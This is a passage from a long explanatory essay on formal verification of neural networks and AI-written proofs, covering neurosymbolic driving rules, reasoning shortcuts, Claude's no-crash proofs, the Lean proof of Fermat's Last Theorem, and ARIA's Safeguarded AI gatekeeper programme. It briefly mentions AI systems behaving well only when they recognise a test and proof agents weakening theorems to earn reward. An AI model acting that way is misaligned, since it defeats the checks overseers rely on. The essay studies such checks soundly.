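They avoid this search by treating the circuit as extra layers of the network and computing interval bounds through all of it. The bounds are looser but still valid. For example, suppose the probability ranges are 0.1 to 0.2 for a car in front, 0.3 to 0.4 for a red light, 0.1 to 0.4 for accelerating and 0.6 to 0.9 for braking. The interval calculation gives a range of 0.648 to 1.152 for P. The upper bound exceeds 1, the maximum for any probability, because the calculation ignores that the probabilities of accelerating and braking add up to 1. With that constraint, the range is 0.792 to 0.963. Even the looser range proves that P stays above 0.5.

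To measure how much this shortcut weakens verification, Manginas and colleagues used a network that reads handwritten digits and a circuit that adds them up. With five digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001, the shortcut proved robustness for 76.7 percent of the sums, and an exact treatment of the circuit proved it for 78.3 percent. The shortcut completed every test, but the exact treatment didn't finish any five-digit sums in 72 hours when they allowed changes of up to 0.01.

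On the driving task, the shortcut took about 0.09 seconds per image. The table shows the share of images for which the shortcut could prove that P stays above 0.5. The middle column compares the permitted change with the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, assuming the usual pixel range of 0 to 1.

| Permitted change | Share of one colour step | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1/400 | 96.8% |
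| 0.00005 | 1/80 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 1/40 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 1/8 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 1/4 | 0% |

The method is fast, but on this task it can only handle changes smaller than any an ordinary image file can record. Interval bounds are very loose for networks with ordinary training, so the method may fail to verify the system even against changes that don't affect it. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter bounds and certified training to help.

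The rule has another weakness that a better verifier wouldn't fix. It compares the outputs of two networks with each other, so if one network misses a red light and the other decides to accelerate, the rule is satisfied and P can be close to 1.

### Do the symbols mean what people intend?

All the designs that reason about the outside world depend on a network to turn pixels into symbols such as "pedestrian". Training the whole system to give the right answers often fails to teach the network the right symbols. When a system gives correct answers that obey the rules but gets the symbols wrong, Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

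In the rule about stopping, pedestrians and red lights have the same effect. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light will therefore make the vehicle stop whenever it should, and will score perfectly in training. The mistake matters when someone reuses the network with a different rule. Suppose an emergency vehicle may drive through a red light as long as there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian is present, this network would report a red light and no pedestrian, so the vehicle would drive on. A proof that the vehicle always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is on would be correct, but it wouldn't protect the pedestrian, because the network wouldn't turn that symbol on.

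*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example. A network has to learn the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 from images, but its training data show only that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. Even if every image must stand for a different digit, eight assignments fit the data, and only one is right. Telling the network which image is the 1 leaves two. (The paper gives four, which would be right if two images could stand for the same digit.) One more label, for the 0 or the 3, leaves only the correct assignment.

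They also wrote a program that lists every assignment the rules allow, so developers can check before training whether the rules are sufficient. Deciding whether the rules allow only the intended assignment is coNP-complete in general, as is proving a property of a ReLU network.

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but it takes a lot of work. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that a handful of labelled examples can be enough if the network also compares each new input with them. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) finds that how the logic is connected to the network makes a large difference. Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open problem to avoid shortcuts without much labelling.

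Even without shortcuts, the network would have learned the right concept only statistically, so it could still miss a pedestrian in dark clothing. A proof about the rules therefore shows only that the car behaves correctly whenever the network recognises what is in front of it. This is useful because it narrows the search for failures to one component, but for a camera-based system, recognition may be the hardest part of the task.

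### Rules extracted from a network

d'Avila Garcez's cycle goes in the other direction, from a trained network to readable rules. Its weak point is the match between the two, which he calls fidelity. If the rules agree with the network on 99 percent of inputs, a proof about the rules says nothing about the network on the remaining 1 percent. Those could be the inputs that matter most. One of the collision avoidance networks, for example, agreed with its table far less often in situations that call for a turn than in those that don't.

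He argues that rules prevent errors from building up over a long chain of reasoning, as they can in a network. This is true as long as the rules are exact. If each of ten rules is wrong in 1 percent of cases, a conclusion that uses all ten could be wrong in up to 10 percent.

Developers could use the extracted rules and discard the network. A proof about the rules would then apply to the system in use, but the system would lose anything the network had learned that the rules don't capture. Developers could instead try to prove that the rules and the network always agree, but this is itself a network verification problem. d'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck of his approach and, for large language models, "a daunting task, if not impossible".

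### Is hand-built structure still worth the effort?

Even if developers can combine the two kinds of AI, they might not want to. In image recognition and translation, researchers spent decades designing features and grammars by hand, and networks that learned from data then did better without them. A developer who adds rules to a network today has to consider whether a larger one will soon do better without them. In December 2025, d'Avila Garcez wrote that relying on scale had failed. Large models have become much more capable since then, which counts against his claim.

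*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, 2026) offers an explanation for the success of learned models. On this view, older computers could hold only a very simplified picture of the world and used explicit reasoning to make up for what it left out. Models need less of this reasoning as they represent more of the world directly.

Sun's main example is a traffic light. It reduces everything happening at a junction to one of three colours, because human drivers can't keep track of every other vehicle. Self-driving cars that constantly exchange their positions and plans might not need it, since each could work out directly whether it is safe to cross. But pedestrians and city councils would still need the light, or something like it, because pedestrians couldn't see what the cars are planning and councils couldn't write laws about the numbers inside a network.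 Sun concludes that symbols are moving from inside AI systems to their interfaces with people, where they serve as specifications, safety rules, explanations and laws.

Sun doesn't test this idea with measurements, and the idea doesn't explain every use of explicit reasoning. The Logic Theorist was given all the axioms its theorems required, but it still had to search for the proofs. Similarly, someone multiplying two large numbers has all the information needed but still has to work out the answer. A richer picture of the world doesn't help with such problems. Combinations like AlphaProof, in which a network proposes steps and an exact checker accepts or rejects them, have done well on them. It seems easier to replace hand-written knowledge about the world with learning than to replace an exact checker.

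If Sun is right about the direction of change, future systems will contain fewer symbols for a verifier to work with. Lemmas like the one about the car in the crosswind would be harder to find, because they describe a component with a narrow, known task. Monitors and output layers would be affected less, since they depend only on what goes in and out. A city could require that no car enters a crossing while the pedestrian light is green, and a monitor in each car could enforce this without anyone understanding the car's network. The monitor would still need the colour of the light as an input. If the light sends its colour by radio, ordinary software can read it, but if the car has to recognise the colour in a camera image, the guarantee again depends on a network.

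## Do AI systems that write proofs close the gap?

In the autumn of 2026, several companies proved properties of ordinary software by pairing a network with an exact checker, as AlphaProof does. Such proofs had long been too expensive for most projects. An earlier success, the operating-system kernel seL4, has only about 8,700 lines of C. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that experts worked on the kernel's specification for years before any proof about it was useful. If AI systems can do much of this work in weeks, they might also help verification catch up with neural networks.

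### Why nobody has to trust the model

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq has a small program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. A language model can search for the proof by any method. If it makes up an invalid step, the kernel rejects the proof, and the model can read the error message and try again. For this reason Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

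It helps that checking is usually much easier than searching. It takes some work to find out whether 8,051 is a prime number, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, which shows that it isn't.

The checker has to be exact because a model can try so many times. Suppose a human reviewer accepts one in every 100 faulty proofs. If a model submits 100 faulty proofs of a false theorem, there is a 63 percent chance that the reviewer accepts at least one. A sound kernel accepts none, however many the model submits.

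However, a proof covers only the part of the system that the theorem describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports random tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The tests found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run, which the proof didn't cover.

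### From fuzz tests to theorems

The largest of these projects is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing.

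Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. For each library, people have written one or more entry points, which are short programs that pass whatever bytes they receive to the library. Every entry point comes with an implicit requirement that no input should make it crash. A fuzzer checks this on a sample of inputs. The researchers turned it into a theorem, which has roughly this form:

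> For every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to be true at a particular point in the program. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, Smith (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

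Attempting a proof can reveal a bug. Suppose, for example, that a program reads a length n from a file, then copies a 4-byte header and n further bytes into a 16-byte buffer. Before copying, it checks that n + 4 is at most 16. The computer stores these numbers in 32 bits, so adding 1 to 4,294,967,295 gives 0. If n is 4,294,967,292, n + 4 comes out as 0, the check passes, and the program writes far beyond the end of the buffer.

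Only four values of n cause this, so tests with a random n would find the bug about once in a billion tries. Real fuzzers do better because they use the results of earlier runs to choose new inputs. To prove the program safe, one has to show that n is at most 12 whenever the check passes. This is true unless the sum has started again from 0. Nothing in the program rules that out, so the proof fails in the same case that causes the bug. If the programmer changes the check to "n is at most 12", the proof succeeds.

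Claude found real bugs during the project, some of which had escaped detection for years, and wrote patches for them.

The theorems apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a model of how Linux behaves. They cover only what the entry points exercise, so the libraries may have other bugs. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these.

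The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Far more computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Zellic, Leip's company, believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The announcement came eight days after Anthropic's. Both projects verify the compiled program instead of its source code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

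### Signal's encryption and Fermat's Last Theorem

A messaging app could run without crashing and still send every message unencrypted. Security is harder to prove than the absence of crashes, and Google DeepMind took it on with AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write proofs in Lean. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions.

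The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's code library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). But the researchers proved properties of compiled code, where a programming mistake can undermine a protocol whose design is secure.

Line counts are only a rough guide to the size of such projects. Kohli and Chaudhuri give more than three million lines for the Signal proof, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines for Anthropic's project instead of 180 million.

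Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and in 2024 mathematicians began a project to translate it into Lean, which they expected to take years. In 2026, Claude agents completed a translation in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the translation has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to work on next.

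The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that mapped which theorems depend on which others, so each agent could see what to prove next. They produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 460 per line of the final proof, so most of this output must have been reasoning and failed attempts. These don't compromise the result when a kernel checks it.

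That project translated an existing proof. Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, has solved open problems. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, it worked autonomously, and a computer checked every proof.

### A network verifier written by an AI system

AI has also sped up the verification of neural networks by writing a verifier, Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

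Vibecheck came second of 13 in the 2026 verification competition. The best verifier on each of the main track's 24 sets of questions gets 100 points, so the maximum total is 2,400. Vibecheck got 2,278.6 points and the winner, α,β-CROWN, got 2,344.0. α,β-CROWN builds on a series of papers that began in 2018. An older verifier from Bak's group, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a GPU.

This shows that a small team can now build a competitive verifier very quickly, though not that a beginner could, because Bak has worked on network verification for years. Vibecheck added little to what verifiers can do. According to Ladner and colleagues, it combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes, all of which existed before. Its developers describe only one part, a fast program for branch and bound on GPUs, as "maybe new". On the small transformers,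 Vibecheck did no better than α,β-CROWN.

Vibecheck also has no kernel to check its results, unlike Lean and Rocq, so a mistake in the proof-search code Claude wrote could lead it to report a false property as proved. It did well on the competition's tests for such mistakes, and it agreed with two other verifiers on how many of the aircraft properties hold. Verifiers written by people have bugs too. According to a summary in The Brief (2026), David Troxell and colleagues tested widely used verifiers on questions with known answers and found a bug and several problems with rounding tolerances.

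If an AI-written verifier produced certificates, as Marabou already can, nobody would need to read the verifier's code, as long as the program that checks the certificates was correct.

### Do the methods carry over from programs to weights?

Apart from Vibecheck, these projects prove things about programs and mathematics, not about a network's weights. Two of the researchers behind the Rocq proofs, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, also led the 2024 work on short proofs about transformers. That work dealt only with tiny transformers that find the largest of four numbers, whereas the Rocq project, using Claude, covered 123 libraries in a few weeks.

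Programs are easier to verify because people write them for reasons that a proof can use. A programmer who adds a check that n is at most 12 does so to keep the copy within the buffer, and the proof uses the check to show that it stays there. Training sets a transformer's weights without such reasons. If there is often no short explanation of why a transformer's small errors cancel out, as Gross and colleagues suspected, then in those cases there is no short proof for a model to find, however fast it searches.

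The size of the models is another difficulty. Kimi K2's trillion weights, written ten per line, would fill 100 billion lines, more than 500 times the length of the Rocq proofs, and the proof itself would add to that. A specialised checker could read the weights from a file instead, but it would still have to calculate with nearly all of them.

The obstacle in 2024 may have been partly labour, since people had to do all of this by hand. AI agents that can keep track of 29,500 theorems might be able to study a much larger network in the same way and find structure that people would miss. This seems plausible to me for some parts of a network, but none of the projects described here has tried it.

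Kleppmann would like AI systems to prove that the code they write is correct, instead of having people review it, and says he would then prefer that code to code written by hand. The proof would be about the code and not the network's weights, so this would work however large the network is. As AI systems write more of the world's software, such proofs could cover a growing share of what they do. The proofs wouldn't cover a medical answer or a decision to brake, which no proof kernel can check.

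### Is it the right theorem?

If proofs become easy to produce, people will spend more of their effort on deciding what to prove, since a valid proof of the wrong property doesn't help. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, argue that this choice is now the bottleneck for software. They give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove that it works, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations must run without interruption.

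A model can also get the theorem wrong when it translates a statement into Lean. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from FaithformBench, a set of tests by Cornish and colleagues. The task was to translate the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The model wrote a theorem in which x is a natural number. But 3ˣ is never 5 when x is a natural number, so the premise is always false. Anything follows from a false premise, so Lean would accept a proof of the wrong step.

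Such errors are common. One agent produced Lean statements that passed the computer's checks for 89.5 percent of a set of graduate-level problems, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. An agent rewarded for finished proofs also has an incentive to weaken a theorem it can't prove.

When a model translates a program into a simplified description and proves things about the description, the description can be wrong as well. The benchmark SysMoBench asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored close to 100 percent on syntax and about 46 percent on agreement with the real program.

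The large projects of 2026 reduced these risks in different ways. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Nobody has to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems, because the kernel checks that they lead to the final one. Anthropic and Theorem took their requirements from tests that people had already written, and they worked with compiled code so that no model had to describe the program. A simple safeguard against the error about 3ˣ is to demand a second proof that some x satisfies the premise.

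Even so, a no-crash theorem is a weak requirement, since a program that exits immediately on any input satisfies it. A patch could therefore make the theorem true by rejecting files that the library ought to accept, and someone has to check that it doesn't. This concern doesn't apply to the libraries that Claude proved crash-free without changing their code.

Stronger requirements can also be short. For a compression program, one such requirement is that unpacking a packed file always gives back the original, which is much closer to what users want. Proofs about an imperfect description can be useful too. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model describe one of Anthropic's programs in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus agree that these bugs were real, but point out that finding them doesn't establish that the code is now correct.

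Keles expects a great deal from formal verification but still feels little confidence on hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean so many different things. They can at least make the meaning clear for ordinary software by writing a better specification, but nobody knows how to write one for a pedestrian detector, and a faster prover doesn't help with writing it.

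### Can faster search get around the worst cases?

Verifying a ReLU network remains coNP-complete no matter who or what writes the proof. If the number of cases doubles with each neuron whose state is undecided, a verifier that is a million times faster can handle only 20 more such neurons.

For software, this matters less than it might seem, because developers can avoid the hard cases. If an AI system can't prove that a program is safe, it can rewrite the program, for example by adding a check, until it can prove the new version safe. The new version may be slightly slower, but users will rarely notice. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is certified training, which can make a network much less accurate.

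A better reason for optimism is that good ideas have sped up network verification before. ReluVal and Neurify, for example, cut the time for one aircraft property from hours to seconds. AI systems that solve open problems in mathematics may well find more such improvements, which could help considerably with networks where verifiers now run out of time, such as the small transformers.

AI systems that write proofs would make little difference where the property is false, as it often is even after certified training. Developers would then need a more robust network, and it is less clear how these systems would help them train one.

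## Could a proof cover what an advanced AI does in the world?

The proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 establish what a program will do. An advanced AI system might also design molecules, run laboratory equipment or manage a power grid, and people who worry about such systems want to know whether the consequences could be harmful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should also give guarantees about these consequences. Its 17 authors include Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

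They argue that testing is not enough for the most capable systems, partly because a system that could recognise a test might behave well only during it. They compare AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers got the rate below 0.4 percent per decade only after they understood the theory better.

### World model, specification and verifier

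"Guaranteed safe AI" is their name for any approach with these parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A proof can cover outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide, if it uses a world model. Otherwise it can cover only a network's inputs and outputs, as Katz and colleagues' proofs did for the collision avoidance networks.

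Suppose a drone has to stay away from a wall in gusty wind. In the world model, the drone moves one metre towards the wall with probability 1/3 and one metre away with probability 2/3 each second. The drone starts 20 metres from the wall, and the specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that it ever hits the wall.

Simulations can't settle this, because the flight has no fixed end. A verifier can settle it with a danger score that is 1 at the wall and halves with every metre of distance, so that V(d) = (1/2)ᵈ. It only has to check that the score doesn't rise on average from one second to the next:

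> 1/3 × 2V(d) + 2/3 × V(d)/2 = V(d)

If the drone hit the wall with probability p, the average score would eventually be at least p. The average never rises, so p can't exceed the starting score of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in 1.05 million. The specification therefore holds for a flight of any length.

The guarantee depends on the figure of 1/3. If the wind really pushes the drone towards the wall with probability 0.4, the chance of a crash is (2/3)²⁰, about one in 3,300. This is more than 300 times the proven limit, even though the proof contains no mistake.

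Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales are separate, so a 5 in one column isn't comparable with a 5 in another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
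| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with learned components for some concepts | Fuzzing that sees only outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people audit | Fuzzing that also looks inside the system |
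| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, short enough for a person to check |

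They say strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Claude's no-crash proofs would be at level 9, while the fuzzing that preceded them is at level 4 or 5.

A world model often has to include people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and accurate. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This keeps the model readable, but the wider the range, the fewer AI actions the verifier can approve.

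They also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification will do so for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is 90 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. A controller that makes ten decisions per second reaches 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. Someone would also have to estimate ε from measurements, so the claim about the real world would be statistical even if the proof were exact.

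### Checking outputs instead of weights

In this scheme, nobody has to understand the network as long as the verifier can show that each output is acceptable before anything acts on it. Proof assistants and Simplex monitors work on the same principle.

One of the paper's examples concerns companies that make DNA to order. Most orders are for useful research, but someone could order a sequence to make a pathogen. An AI "bioengineering agent" would screen the orders:

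- The specification is to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept beneficial ones. The risk from an accepted sequence has to stay below a cautious limit.
- The world model describes how molecular structures are related to disease.
- The verifier checks the agent's evidence that the risk from the ordered sequence is below the limit, and the company makes the DNA only if the evidence passes.

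There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters, but the verifier has to check only the one in the order. This avoids the main difficulty in verifying a network, which is that the proof must cover every permitted input.

The hard part is the world model, which would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does in the human body, perhaps in combination with sequences from other suppliers. A narrower specification could require only that the machine never make certain known pathogens. This requires modeling much less biology, and Dalrymple and colleagues count it among the tasks that researchers could tackle early. But it would allow a harmful sequence that nobody had thought to list.

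Another of the paper's examples, translating a program from C to Rust, has a much simpler world model, which covers the inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. This example looks within reach after the software proofs of 2026. An agent that designs ways to stabilise the climate is at the other extreme. The paper describes the agent's world model only as "a model of complex climate dynamics under various intervention regimes".

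### Do we know enough about the physical world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that a proof needs rules to reason from, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replies that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity completely cover everyday conditions, and that engineers have built practical models on top of them. Some scientists are already translating such models into Lean.

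Omohundro may well be right about the laws, but knowing them doesn't make the calculations feasible. The exact quantum state of 300 particles, each with two possible states, can take 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) numbers to describe. Engineers instead use approximations with measured constants, and add a safety margin for whatever the approximations leave out. A proof based on such an approximation is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Those measurements are very good for a car's brakes, but there is no comparable approximation for the effects of an unfamiliar DNA sequence, so Dickson's objection stands.

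Dickson also objects that data about the current state of the world are too poor to predict what will happen next. How much this matters depends on how errors grow. In the earlier braking example, an error of 3 metres in the measured distance meant only that the car needed 3 more metres. But if errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

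Omohundro's general answer is to design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about any existing system. This is a good answer for machines, because engineers can choose designs in which errors stay small. But they can't redesign the weather or the human body, and some of the worst things an advanced AI might do involve systems like these.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a different reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the scenarios people fear most involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would be possible only if sufficiently accurate models of the world can exist. However, an AI could cause great harm with a model that is accurate about just one plan, while a verifier needs a model that is accurate about every way an approved action could do harm.

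Dickson's third objection is that proofs don't carry over easily to physical systems. Anyone who receives a program with a proof can run a proof checker on their own copy, but with a machine they have to find out whether it matches the description in the proof, and whether it still does after a year of wear or tampering. Omohundro and Max Tegmark, a physicist and coauthor of the paper, would start with simple components, such as sensors and processors. Each would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then combine these components into larger systems. This could work for computers, which use huge numbers of identical parts, but it would help less with a laboratory or a hospital.

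Proofs about software can still hold when the software runs in a physical machine. From 2012 to 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which built formally verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. Nora Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that expert attackers could not break the software. But the proofs covered only the software, so they couldn't show that the helicopter would fly safely through a storm.

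Omohundro wants to prove that infrastructure can withstand attacks by AI systems, which is closer to HACMS than to a proof that an advanced AI always behaves safely. An example from his debate with critics shows why proofs about infrastructure are easier. Proving that a server never reveals a password requires modeling that server, while proving that an AI agent's ordinary-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would require modeling every server the agent can reach.

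### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, likes formal verification but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some papers promise too much. Even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools, and conclusions that assume exact arithmetic don't apply to the real model, which uses rounded numbers.

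This is a strong objection to verifying the weights of large models, and the results of the verification competition support it. But it doesn't apply to a design that only checks outputs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, which isn't a direct reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Tegmark suggests another way around the objection. Developers would train a network to do a task, use an automated tool to extract what it has learned as ordinary code, and prove that the code is correct.

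Tegmark and Ziming Liu tried this with a small network they had trained to add binary numbers. Their tool turned the network into a Python program, and they used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. This is the kind of exact correctness that György and colleagues want from learning. But people already knew a short algorithm for addition, and Tegmark calls the result a toy example.

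He expects that most of the weights in a large language model store facts, and that developers could therefore separate out the much smaller part containing the algorithms and prove things about it. Even if this works, a medical answer can be wrong because a stored fact is wrong, and a proof about the algorithms wouldn't reveal the error.

In a second objection, aimed at guaranteed safe AI, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because its designers then have to convince everyone that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

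The advantage they describe is real but limited. In the drone example, writing down the probability of 1/3 lets a meteorologist object to it, but someone still has to find the right figure. For DNA, the missing knowledge is far greater. Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed requiring synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what all human DNA and RNA does. AI could make that progress much faster, but researchers would still need experiments to learn which premises are true.

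Tegmark mainly argues that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python, so people could trust a proof without understanding the AI system that produced it. Tegmark also predicted that AI would revolutionise formal verification, and it has begun to do so for software. Neither point answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because a proof checker can't verify that the world model is accurate.

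Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Explicit software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some developers will keep using neural networks for them. A tool also easily becomes an agent if someone repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answers. Tegmark would deal with such competition by making artificial general intelligence illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell a drug without figures on its side effects. That could work if enough countries agreed to it and could enforce it.

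### What has ARIA built, and what did it change?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple launched it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields behind a verified "gatekeeper". The demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

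ARIA's plan had three parts: tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs; £18 million for machine-learning research; and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on the applications. ARIA's intended fields included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

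In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund would probably arrive without it, so ARIA moved the money to the tools.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Both reasons support Hatfield-Dodds's point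 about competition. A gatekeeper provides little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one.

Much of the work so far has been on foundations. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, whose goal is a common set of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. One team working on applications interviewed more than 80 people in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now working with companies to test possible uses.

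For harder systems, Ammann's plan relies partly on certificates like the drone's danger score. Nobody could write such a score by hand for a power grid with a neural controller, but developers can train a second network to calculate it. The verifier must then check that the score has the right properties, which Ammann expects to be far easier than finding the score. But the verifier still has to check a neural network, and the networks of this kind in the 2026 verification competition were very small.

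Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because the world model can be much smaller. Attackers who can only send data to a system are limited to what its code and hardware allow. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), estimates that such attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers, which proofs about code wouldn't prevent.

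ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone reviews the results in the last week. The programme includes this attack week because, as ARIA acknowledges, a specification may be incomplete and the threat model may leave out real attacks. It therefore combines proof with the direct search for problems that Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

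### Expert assessments since 2025

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 report by an international group of researchers on priorities for AI safety, found that techniques of this kind could not yet provide strong assurance about the most capable AI systems. The software proofs of 2026 don't overturn this finding, because they concern programs rather than what those systems do in the world.

Ammann's plan of May 2026 is a later assessment by someone with strong reasons to be optimistic. Ammann expects AI to greatly expand what people can verify, starting with software, and aims to return to fields such as energy and transport as the tools improve. But the plan says that an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. It also lists an unsolved problem that is close to Dickson's third objection, which is how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about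 the system in front of them.

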